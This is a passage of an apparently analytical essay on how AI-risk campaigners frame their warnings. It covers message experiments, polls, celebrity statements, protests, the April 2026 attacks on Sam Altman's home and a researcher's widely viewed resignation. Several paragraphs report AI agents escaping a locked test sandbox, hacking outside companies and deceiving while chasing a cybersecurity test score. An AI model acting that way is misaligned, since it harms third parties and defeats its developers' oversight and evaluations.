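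The lab's funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, which has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. A result that puts environmental harms first suits that funder. The lab registered its plans in advance, which left it less room to choose a favourable analysis. Other climate organisations' interest in the result is no reason to think it false. An independent replication would still be useful.

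The American and British tests had similar results for extinction but not for jobs, which came first in the American test and well behind the environment in the British one. The results for jobs differ partly because the tests covered different themes. The American test had no environmental messages, and the British one had no argument about children and AI companions, so each left out a strong contender. The countries and the measures also differed.

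Extinction looks less hopeless as a message when people rate concerns one at a time, because a message can lose to others without leaving people indifferent. Travis M. asked people to rate 16 concerns on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant "somewhat concerned". Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control rated highest, followed by jobs. All but one concern averaged above 2, including superintelligence, defined as AI that outperforms people at almost everything. The exception was the possibility that AI itself might suffer. However, superintelligence isn't the same as extinction, and the survey measured worry, not action.

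### What leading with extinction can still do

Readers in these tests see an argument once, for a few minutes at most. In a campaign, people hear the argument repeatedly for months from people they know, and events may change how it sounds to them. Repetition might help an unfamiliar idea more than a familiar one like unemployment, or it might make the idea tiresome. None of the tests can show which would happen. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the public has already had three years of extinction warnings without a mass movement. That is a fair objection, but many stories about AI and jobs appeared over the same period, and they didn't produce a mass movement either.

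An average can also hide the few people a young movement most needs. Suppose an extinction message persuades three readers in 100 to volunteer their evenings and bores the rest, while a message about jobs gets 30 signatures and no volunteers. The jobs message would win any test like these, but the extinction message might build a stronger organisation. This is plausible because Trippenbach and colleagues write that early warnings of mortal danger are what moved people like themselves to act. But PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew only about 300 people. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got 1,800 signatures, though signing is much easier than marching.

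Warnings about extinction have worked better with some audiences than with the general public. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, three people at the campaign group ControlAI used them to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. The essay supports continuing that work and objects only to using extinction to build mass pressure. Nobody tested another message for comparison, so one about jobs or child safety might have persuaded the parliamentarians too.

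Alarming messages about AI can certainly attract attention. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI, told an audience of creators that a video about an AI system resorting to blackmail flopped until he put "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views. In September 2026 an extinction warning by Coxon, who had resigned from an AI company, also spread very widely, which suggests that people don't automatically turn away from the subject. But attention doesn't always lead to action. In the 63-country climate experiment, people most wanted to share the gloomy message, yet those who saw it planted fewer trees.

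The choice of frame also affects which laws people ask for. Someone angry about a data centre wants it stopped or moved, and a parent frightened by a chatbot wants age checks, but neither demand does much about an AI system that could escape its developers' control. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that campaigns could stall at parental controls or content warnings that calm the public without giving governments any new ability to oversee AI. They hope for broader measures, including safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could apply to both kinds of risk.

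Those measures overlap less than their names suggest. Testing whether a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to kill himself won't show whether the model can break into other computers. An auditor needs different skills for each test, and a regulator can require one without the other. But both kinds of measure use inspectors, reporting duties and powers to demand documents, which a government can later use for other purposes.

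Campaigning on everyday harms can also be dishonest. A campaigner who worries about jobs as well as extinction can lead with jobs and mislead nobody, but one who campaigns on data centres' water use because it polls well, while privately thinking the problem is trivial, is misleading people. Opponents would welcome evidence of this. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, already blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI, and he could quote a published strategy for using everyday worries to win laws against catastrophe. Local campaigners might also feel used.

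No one knows how much trust campaigners would lose this way, because none of the tests told people who was behind the message or why. Researchers could easily find out by showing everyone the same advertisement about jobs and telling half of them that the group behind it is mainly worried about extinction. If that information barely reduced support, campaigners could be open about their reasons, and much of the dispute about honesty would disappear.

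### Whether worry about near harms broadens

The strategy depends on people who are first drawn in by worries about jobs or children going on to worry about catastrophe, or at least on legislators doing so. Concerns about AI tend to go together. In Travis M.'s survey, every pair of the 16 concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single underlying tendency accounted for about half the variation in people's answers. Someone worried about jobs was therefore more likely than average to worry about superintelligence.

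This result would appear if worry spreads from one harm to another, but also if some people are warier of AI, or of everything, and would have been just as worried about superintelligence if they had never thought about jobs. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments help only a little, because their finding about distraction concerns the effect of extinction headlines on worry about present harms, not the reverse.

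The most direct evidence comes from Engagious, a firm that runs focus groups in which people turn a dial to show how they feel as they listen. In July and August 2026, it tested a message on conservative and liberal men and women. The script started with current problems such as jobs, harm to children and data centres, then covered catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation. The researchers expected that starting with familiar problems would make the catastrophic risks more credible.

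In the first round this didn't work well enough. To make catastrophe plausible, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing but conservatives didn't, although both groups had just heard about problems they cared about. For the second round, the researchers replaced these warnings with a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed "sandbox" meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

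So worry about near harms did not broaden by itself, at least among conservatives, and a real event seems to have been needed. The evidence is thin. Engagious does not report how many people took part, and the script changed in other ways between rounds, including an open admission that the subject sounded like science fiction. Nobody heard about the incident before the everyday problems, so the order may not have mattered. If the incident did make the difference, the rankings from the American and British tests may be out of date, because both tests took place before it.

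It may matter more to campaigners that people in the first round supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems for risks, compulsory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Larger polls in 2023 had found the same thing, with far more Americans wanting a regulator than fearing extinction. If that holds, voters don't need to fear catastrophe to back some of the laws wanted by people who do. They would need to care enough for the issue to affect their vote, which a focus group can't measure.

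Laws could also broaden to cover more harms even if people's own concerns stay narrow. Trippenbach and colleagues compare AI to the environment, where separate worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy eventually became a single cause, though they call this a way of thinking about the problem, not a prediction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers a closer precedent in Britain's Online Safety Act. The death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful material on Instagram, strengthened the campaign for the Act. The Act went far beyond her case, covering how platforms moderate content and check ages, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

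The Act shows that a law can expand beyond the tragedy that prompted it, but so far it covers only harms that people suffer online, not hypothetical dangers. California's record doesn't clearly show that laws on present harms lead to laws on hypothetical ones either. In 2025 its legislature passed a law on companion chatbots and another that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but these were separate bills in the same session. An earlier, stronger bill on catastrophic risk had reached the governor's desk the year before, when there was no chatbot law to build on.

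## New messengers and the data-centre protests, 2025 to summer 2026

In the message tests, people read arguments with no speaker attached, whereas public warnings come from particular people. Until 2025, these were usually AI researchers, company heads or writers from the founding community. From autumn 2025, conservative broadcasters, a prince, an adviser to the Pope and people who make science videos for a living also gave warnings. Meanwhile, many more Americans turned against data centres near their homes, mostly for reasons unrelated to extinction.

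### A bestseller

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. They start with that argument rather than with more familiar concerns such as jobs or chatbots.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached seventh place on the New York Times list for combined print and electronic nonfiction, and eighth for hardcovers, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post celebrating the result. Members of the founding community had worked hard to get it there, and MIRI (2026) later told them that the book might never have made the list without their help. Some of the early buyers presumably agreed with the book already.

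Interviews probably reached more outsiders than the book did. MIRI (2025) counted millions of views for the two men's appearances, which included Ezra Klein's and Sam Harris's podcasts. The book's endorsers included the television host Whoopi Goldberg, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and a retired three-star general. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million on all its work in 2025, and said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned.

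There is much less evidence that the book changed minds. MIRI's staff found that strangers had become more aware of the issue, and several members of Congress told them the book had influenced their thinking. But politicians tend to be polite to authors, and people who often talk about AI are poor judges of how much others have heard. MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's effect and wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments worked. Reviewers were divided. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier found the book more accessible but less coherent than its authors' earlier writing, and couldn't guess whether newcomers would find it convincing.

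At the Harvard event in March 2026, 93% of the people Kestin and Soares surveyed before Soares spoke already agreed with the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of American voters had agreed with the same sentence. The talk raised the share of Harvard respondents who strongly agreed from 73% to 85%, but the audience included few doubters to win over.

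### A statement from people who agree on little else

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. This asked for much more than the one-sentence statement of 2023, which had not called for any particular policy.

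The signatories were also more varied. Hinton and Bengio signed again. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) also lists evangelical Christian leaders and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* adds Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and Susan Rice, a former national security official. If people take cues from leaders they trust, a list like this gives both conservatives and progressives somebody to follow. It also helped the statement reach new audiences. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported the statement on its website, where readers were unlikely to come across an essay from LessWrong.

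The Future of Life Institute said that more than 15,000 people had signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* by the end of launch day. The count on the statement's website later reached 71,390, including 5,000 signatures that the campaign group Ekō collected, and the institute's list of open letters has since put the total at 134,015. Even if every signatory were American, that would be only about one in 2,000 American adults.

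Signing a statement shows that a person agrees with it, but usually not that they have changed their mind. Along with the statement, the institute publicised a poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), in which 64% of 2,000 US adults said that superhuman AI should wait until people could control it and make it safe, or should never be developed. The interviews ended on 5 October, more than two weeks before the statement came out, so most Americans already leaned towards the statement's position before any celebrity asked them to support it.

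In March 2026 the institute published a broader declaration, whose backers included labour unions and a conservative think tank. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The allies share the declaration's demands, which included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable, but their reasons differ more, since many of the new allies don't share the fear of extinction.

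### Paying for an audience

Campaigners also began to pay people who already had an audience, to reach more viewers. The videos on the British non-profit ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

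Other groups did the same on a larger scale. The Future of Life Institute funded 30 projects through a digital media programme that planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their work in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, makes TikTok videos about AI and work for an audience that is about 70% women, many of them in East Africa or the African diaspora. She said that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room".

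Creators can also translate technical ideas into plain language. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research group, told the fellows that nobody outside the field would understand terms like "mesa-optimizers" (AI systems that develop goals of their own during training). He had more success telling people in bars and airports, "I think we might all die", which usually made them want to hear more. Ladish later appeared in a widely watched video with Senator Sanders and in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary released in March 2026. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube.

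These numbers are hard to interpret. Some of the sponsored videos never mention the worst forecasts and cover topics such as how quickly AI is improving, so not every viewing counts as exposure to warnings about extinction. A popular messenger may also doubt those warnings. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he takes the warnings seriously but leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". That may make him more credible to sceptical viewers, who can see that he isn't a campaigner, or it may reassure them that there's nothing to worry about. Campaigners could test this by showing the videos as advertisements in randomly chosen towns and surveying people there and elsewhere a month later. No results from such a test have appeared.

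### In Parliament and on the pavement

ControlAI's work in Westminster had a tiny audience but a clearer result. Its staff persuaded at least a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, a commitment that people who watch a video don't make. Public backing is still a long way from a law, but supporters take cues from their parliamentarians, so a briefing can influence more people than attend it.

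Protesters have found it harder to gather a crowd. PauseAI, which wants governments to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, drew its largest crowd, about 300 people, in London. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, has said that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer. That would be a serious handicap for a protest group that recruits mainly from the community where concern about AI risk began. In 2025 a few activists in Britain, India and the San Francisco Bay Area tried hunger strikes instead. Michaël Trazzi spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London office because he thought a company could easily ignore a one-day protest. He later organised the San Francisco march of March 2026, where protesters demanded, among other things, that company heads promise to pause if all their competitors did too.

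Supporters of protest think it can work even when few people take part. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab cites Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the group's tactics, and the group said it had failed, but the lab credits it with making insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate groups win policy changes. Researchers call this a radical flank effect. Rogers warns that the effect can also be negative, especially if people turn to violence, because the whole movement may then "feel tarnished".

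### Does it matter who delivers the warning?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the same warning about AI catastrophe works better from some speakers than from others, so campaigners' beliefs about the best messenger rest on indirect evidence.

The closest experiment concerns AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read nothing or to read a positive or negative text attributed to a scientist or a journalist. People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered ratings by 28.4 points when it was attributed to a scientist and by 30.4 when it was attributed to a journalist. The positive text raised them by about 20 points with either attribution. The speaker made a clear difference to only one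 outcome, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many comparisons that difference could easily be chance.

So the content of the text mattered far more than the speaker. But the journalist in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority, and neither speaker belonged to a party or stood to gain from the message. Neither this result nor the climate videos with conservative speakers can show whether a conservative would believe Bannon sooner than Yudkowsky.

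Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, took statements about AI by well-known people, removed the names and asked American voters whether they agreed. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI is working against ordinary workers. Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. The Pope's words evidently appeal to people who don't know they are his. Adding his name to a random half of the questionnaires would have shown whether it increased agreement.

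A Bryson Gillette poll found that Americans trusted university AI researchers and international bodies most for guidance on AI safety, but that one in five trusted nobody. Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, 30% trusted nobody, so the people most inclined to listen to a warning may also be among the most suspicious of whoever gives it. People mostly heard about AI from social media, traditional news and science communicators. As with the Dutch farmers, people may hear about a subject from one source but be convinced by another.

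Being called an expert may help a messenger less on AI than on climate. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used a national probability panel and found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. This is understandable, since AI scientists are also building the technology. But views of AI scientists were less politically divided, which helps anyone trying to reach both parties.

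In a comment on *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy*, someone who had worked on the Existential Risk Observatory's research advised campaigners to get Hinton, Bengio and Russell into the biggest media outlets possible. That may be good advice, but the Observatory's comparisons changed the story along with the speaker, so they can't isolate the speaker's effect. In the AI Impacts poll, the appeal to expert opinion did worse than any other argument. A reader of that poll suggested repeating it with named experts, including Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses the danger. Famous company heads didn't convince the conservatives whom Engagious studied, but they are a different kind of messenger from the company insiders who spoke out in September 2026.

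Rethink Priorities found that women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI, and more supportive of both regulation and a pause. Women also made up 55% of the people in Bryson Gillette's survey who wanted superhuman AI delayed or banned. These findings don't support some critics' suspicion that women in particular tune out because the best-known people warning about AI are mostly men. If people mainly judged a warning by whether the speaker resembled them, women should have been less worried than men. Women might be even more worried if they heard from more women, though, and they may be warier of AI for reasons unrelated to any campaign, so the findings don't prove that the messenger is irrelevant. They do suggest that a shortage of female messengers matters more for who joins the movement than for who agrees with it.

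### Neighbours against data centres

While campaigners looked for better messengers, a larger opposition grew with little help from them. Companies were proposing AI data centres all over the United States. These warehouses full of computers take up a lot of land and use enormous amounts of electricity, as well as water for cooling, and residents began going to planning meetings to object.

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, 48% strongly. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and Gallup had never recorded opposition above 63% in 25 years of asking about nuclear plants. Transformer reported that an NBC News poll from around the same time found voters' views of AI were more negative, on balance, than their views of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries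 out deportations.

Gallup had not asked about data centres before, so its poll can't show whether opposition had been growing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a repeated survey in which the share opposed to new data centres nearby rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, a jump too large to be chance. Majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) were opposed, as were 70% of adults under 30, the age group one might expect to mind new technology least.

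Annenberg's 49% and Gallup's 71% come from almost the same weeks. Most of the gap is probably because Annenberg offered a middle option, which a quarter of its respondents chose in the summer, and Gallup didn't.

Gallup also asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centres use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth were concerned about traffic, crowding or the loss of land they wanted for something else, and a similar share about higher bills and other costs. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI itself, but only a minority of opponents mentioned them. Supporters mostly talked about jobs.

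Opponents of data centres got results. By summer, Annenberg noted, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres, and protesters had rallied in dozens of states. No government had paused the development of AI itself. A count of blocked projects would overstate how much computing power the protests prevented, because permit pauses delay many projects without cancelling them, and a company that gives up on one county can apply in the next. In November, voters in many places would decide on ballot measures about data centres.

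### The same worry, or a useful neighbour?

Some campaigners see the data-centre protests as the mass movement that AI safety never managed to build. Alex McCoy of Humans First calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centres the "symptoms" of an unaccountable industry, and thinks people worried about extinction are describing the same problem. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains AI risk to the public, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved into AI safety, expects an alliance between the protesters and AI safety advocates to go badly because they disagree on basic facts, such as how much water data centres use.

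Americans' opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in 2026 but their worry about AI did not rise, which suggests that the two are separate concerns. The share who expected AI to harm the country over the next decade went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about two thirds. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that 29% of people who used AI often expected it to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who never used it, but the two groups opposed data centres almost equally, at 60% and 64%.

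The worries are still somewhat connected. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, reading about AI's energy use also made people 10.5 points gloomier, on the 200-point scale, about AI's effect on humanity. So an environmental message can raise broader worries, at least for a few minutes in a survey. Four months of real protests had no such visible effect on the country. The experimental effect may fade quickly, or people who argue about a data centre may hear mostly about wells and power lines and little about AI.

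On this evidence, the data-centre movement is separate from the movement concerned about AI risk, but could be an ally. The two share an opponent and could share some demands, such as more public control over where and how fast companies build. A statewide or national halt to construction might slow the training of the most powerful systems, but blocking a single data centre mostly moves it elsewhere. An alliance would also need patience from both sides, because residents who have won their planning dispute have no particular reason to stay involved in the debate about superintelligence.

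### The attacks of April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house, but released them while the investigation continued. Those two reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

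The first suspect had written online about AI and human extinction and, according to Transformer, had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. An account in his name had also posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI, which doesn't allow its members to do anything illegal, said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It had faced a similar problem in late 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had supposedly made. Reports linked that activist to Stop AI, a separate protest group, and both PauseAI and Stop AI issued statements against violence.

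Opponents of the movement quickly used the attack against it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that industry figures, including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the inflammatory language of "doomers". The political committees that OpenAI, Meta and allies of President Trump had funded to oppose regulation already used the word often. Before the attack, those committees had mostly accused the movement of holding back American progress and helping Anthropic, but afterwards its critics could also call it dangerous.

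The accusation deserves a serious answer, because the argument that a few companies are about to kill everyone might well persuade somebody that violence is justified. The book recommends an international agreement, and its website carries a draft treaty. But a writer can't control how readers act, and some advocates have been careless. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him just over two weeks later, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that people ought to respond to the AI race by setting fire to the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the companies shut down.

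Transformer partly blames the founding community's insularity, arguing that the community raised the alarm before it had built a movement that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. It draws a comparison with climate activists, who spent decades telling the public that the stakes were existential without setting off a wave of attacks on oil executives. The comparison is some evidence that alarming language doesn't reliably produce violence. It is weaker evidence that a bigger movement would have prevented this attack, since the suspect had found an organised, law-abiding group and taken part in its discussions.

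Many of the people who cheered the attack online seemed to be angry at billionaires rather than worried about extinction. Some asked, under their own names, where they could contribute to the suspects' bail, much as others had celebrated the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Social media comments are a poor guide to public opinion, but these make it harder to argue that campaigners' warnings caused the sympathy for the violence.

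The attack has had no visible effect on public opinion about AI. Annenberg surveyed Americans in the weeks before it and again two to three months later, and found the same level of support for more regulation both times. The attack may have had a larger effect on the movement's reputation, but the survey didn't ask about campaigners, and most people couldn't have named any. The damage may be greater in Washington. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that works on fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the large sums going to the rival camps had already led policymakers to treat AI safety as a side to join or oppose, when they needed to pay more attention to AI's effects on civil rights.

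## The Coxon resignation and the polls of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, many of those warning about AI were also building it. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic announced a similar incident within about a week. Sam Altman said OpenAI's breach was the first he had experienced "viscerally", and that AI companies might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt.

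### The employees' letter and the resignation

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the work. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An early count was 1,171 signatories, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the higher count the next day.

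Unlike the one-sentence statement of 2023, the July letter made a specific request and didn't mention extinction. It asked only for the means to slow down, not a slowdown, so executives could sign it while their companies kept training new models.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as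 careful. He urged other researchers to demand different conditions.

Coxon was more measured in an interview the next day, reported in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. "Whistleblower" is therefore slightly misleading, since he was mostly predicting the effects of competition rather than exposing something Anthropic had hidden.

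Several of his colleagues then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

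Some of these insiders belonged to the founding community. Hubinger, for example, was one of the experts who had defended the field's early theoretical work in McLean's interviews. Years of quiet recruitment had put people who worried about extinction into senior jobs at the companies, and in September some of them used those positions to address the public.

### The size of the audience

*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Forlini (2026) reported that the announcement had over 150 million views by 10 September. X can count several views from one user, so the number of people who saw it was smaller than the number of views.

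Nobody who had previously resigned with a similar warning had drawn nearly as many views as Coxon. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", and got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon got about 150 times as many as Sharma in roughly the same length of time.

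Politicians reacted within two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent who sides with the Democrats, agreed with Coxon and promised legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A week later the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen said "we need to pump the brakes" until there were rules (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

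Not all of this was a response to Coxon. Sanders was already working on the bill, and more than a hundred British parliamentarians had backed AI safety measures after ControlAI's briefings. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned just before Coxon resigned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. But Lichtenberg found no earlier resignation or letter that drew such a quick response from both parties.

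### Why this warning spread

Coxon gave up money to speak. He resigned from Anthropic after four months, and his shares would have started to vest after six. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. His resignation helps to answer the common suspicion that talk of doom is advertising for powerful products, but only partly, because he still owns shares in OpenAI.

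The sacrifice can't explain most of the audience, however, because Axios revealed it only after the post had passed 115 million views. Being an insider doesn't explain why Coxon reached so many more people than Leike, Sharma and Hinton, who had also been insiders and quit. But it may still have been necessary to be an insider, since an outsider making the same claim would have had less standing to describe what AI researchers believe.

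Public confirmation by colleagues was newer. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) found the replies from Hubinger and others more shocking than the resignation. People can dismiss someone who quits as disgruntled, but Hubinger still worked for Anthropic and had nothing obvious to gain by agreeing. The estimate was close to the typical machine learning researcher's in 2022, but most of the public had presumably never heard a senior employee say this about their own company's work.

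The timing doesn't settle whether the replies caused the spread. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) was already reporting Hubinger's reply early on 9 September, so the confirmation and the first tens of millions of views came on the same night. Hourly view counts would help, because if the post was already spreading at full speed before Hubinger replied, the reply can't have started the spread.

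Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres. When Hinton resigned in 2023, hardly anyone was campaigning against them. By September 2026, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both welcomed the industry and then moved to restrict it. People who were already angry with AI companies may have been more likely to believe and share an accusation against them.

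This is plausible for politicians, who had just learned that opposing the industry could be popular. It is less convincing for the public's fear of extinction, because in Annenberg's surveys opposition to data centres rose during 2026 but the share of Americans expecting AI to harm the country did not. If anger about data centres mattered a lot, people living near a disputed project should have been more likely than others to share Coxon's post, and their concern about AI should have risen more in September.

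AI systems had also become more capable, and the July escapes gave the warning an example that earlier warnings lacked. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that one of its models had made a mathematical breakthrough and that the company had begun training another model significantly more powerful than anything it had released. A claim about future superhuman systems probably sounded less far-fetched than it had in 2023.

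But *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its breach, with more than a thousand signatures, and caused far less stir. In Engagious' focus groups that summer, most people had not heard about the Hugging Face incident. So capable AI was not enough by itself. Wording may explain part of the difference, since a request for "technical and governance tools" is much harder to get excited about than one person saying that his employer is gambling with everybody's lives.

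Luck is the least satisfying explanation, but a serious one, because a small difference in how often people repost something can greatly change how many see it. Suppose a post gets a million views at first, and every 100 views lead, through reposts, to another 90. The first million views lead to 900,000 more, then 810,000, and so on, until the total reaches 10 million. If every 100 views lead to 99 more instead, the total is 100 million. A 10% increase in reposting makes the audience ten times as large. An audience 150 times as large therefore doesn't mean that the public had become 150 times as receptive. A small advantage from any of the other causes, or an early repost by someone with a huge following, could have been enough to set off an availability cascade, in which people took the post's popularity as a reason to believe it.

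Several causes probably combined. Confirmation by serving colleagues is a strong candidate, because earlier resignations lacked it. The effects of anger about data centres and of more capable AI are harder to separate, because both grew over the same months. Comparing countries would help, since people everywhere heard about the same AI systems but only some countries had a large movement against data centres. If the next few insiders who resign with their colleagues' backing also reach tens of millions of people, the size of Coxon's audience was probably not luck.

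### Would people trust an insider?

Researchers could test how much Coxon's position mattered by showing people the same text, attributed at random to a chief executive, a current researcher, a researcher who had resigned, or a researcher who had resigned and given up shares. Half of each group could then see the colleagues' replies. Without such a test, the nearest evidence comes from polls about company leaders, who are a different kind of insider.

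Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a mid-September poll for Politico. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believed it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful or important. The two findings are compatible, since anyone who believes that executives sincerely fear what they are building has a good reason not to trust them.

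An employee who leaves avoids part of this problem, because he is no longer building the thing he warns about. Coxon said less about what should happen next, and Forlini complained that he never said what the public was supposed to do. He directed his request to other researchers, so it gave most readers nothing to do. If the warning worked like other fear appeals, a remedy that people believed in would have made it more persuasive.

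### What the autumn polls asked

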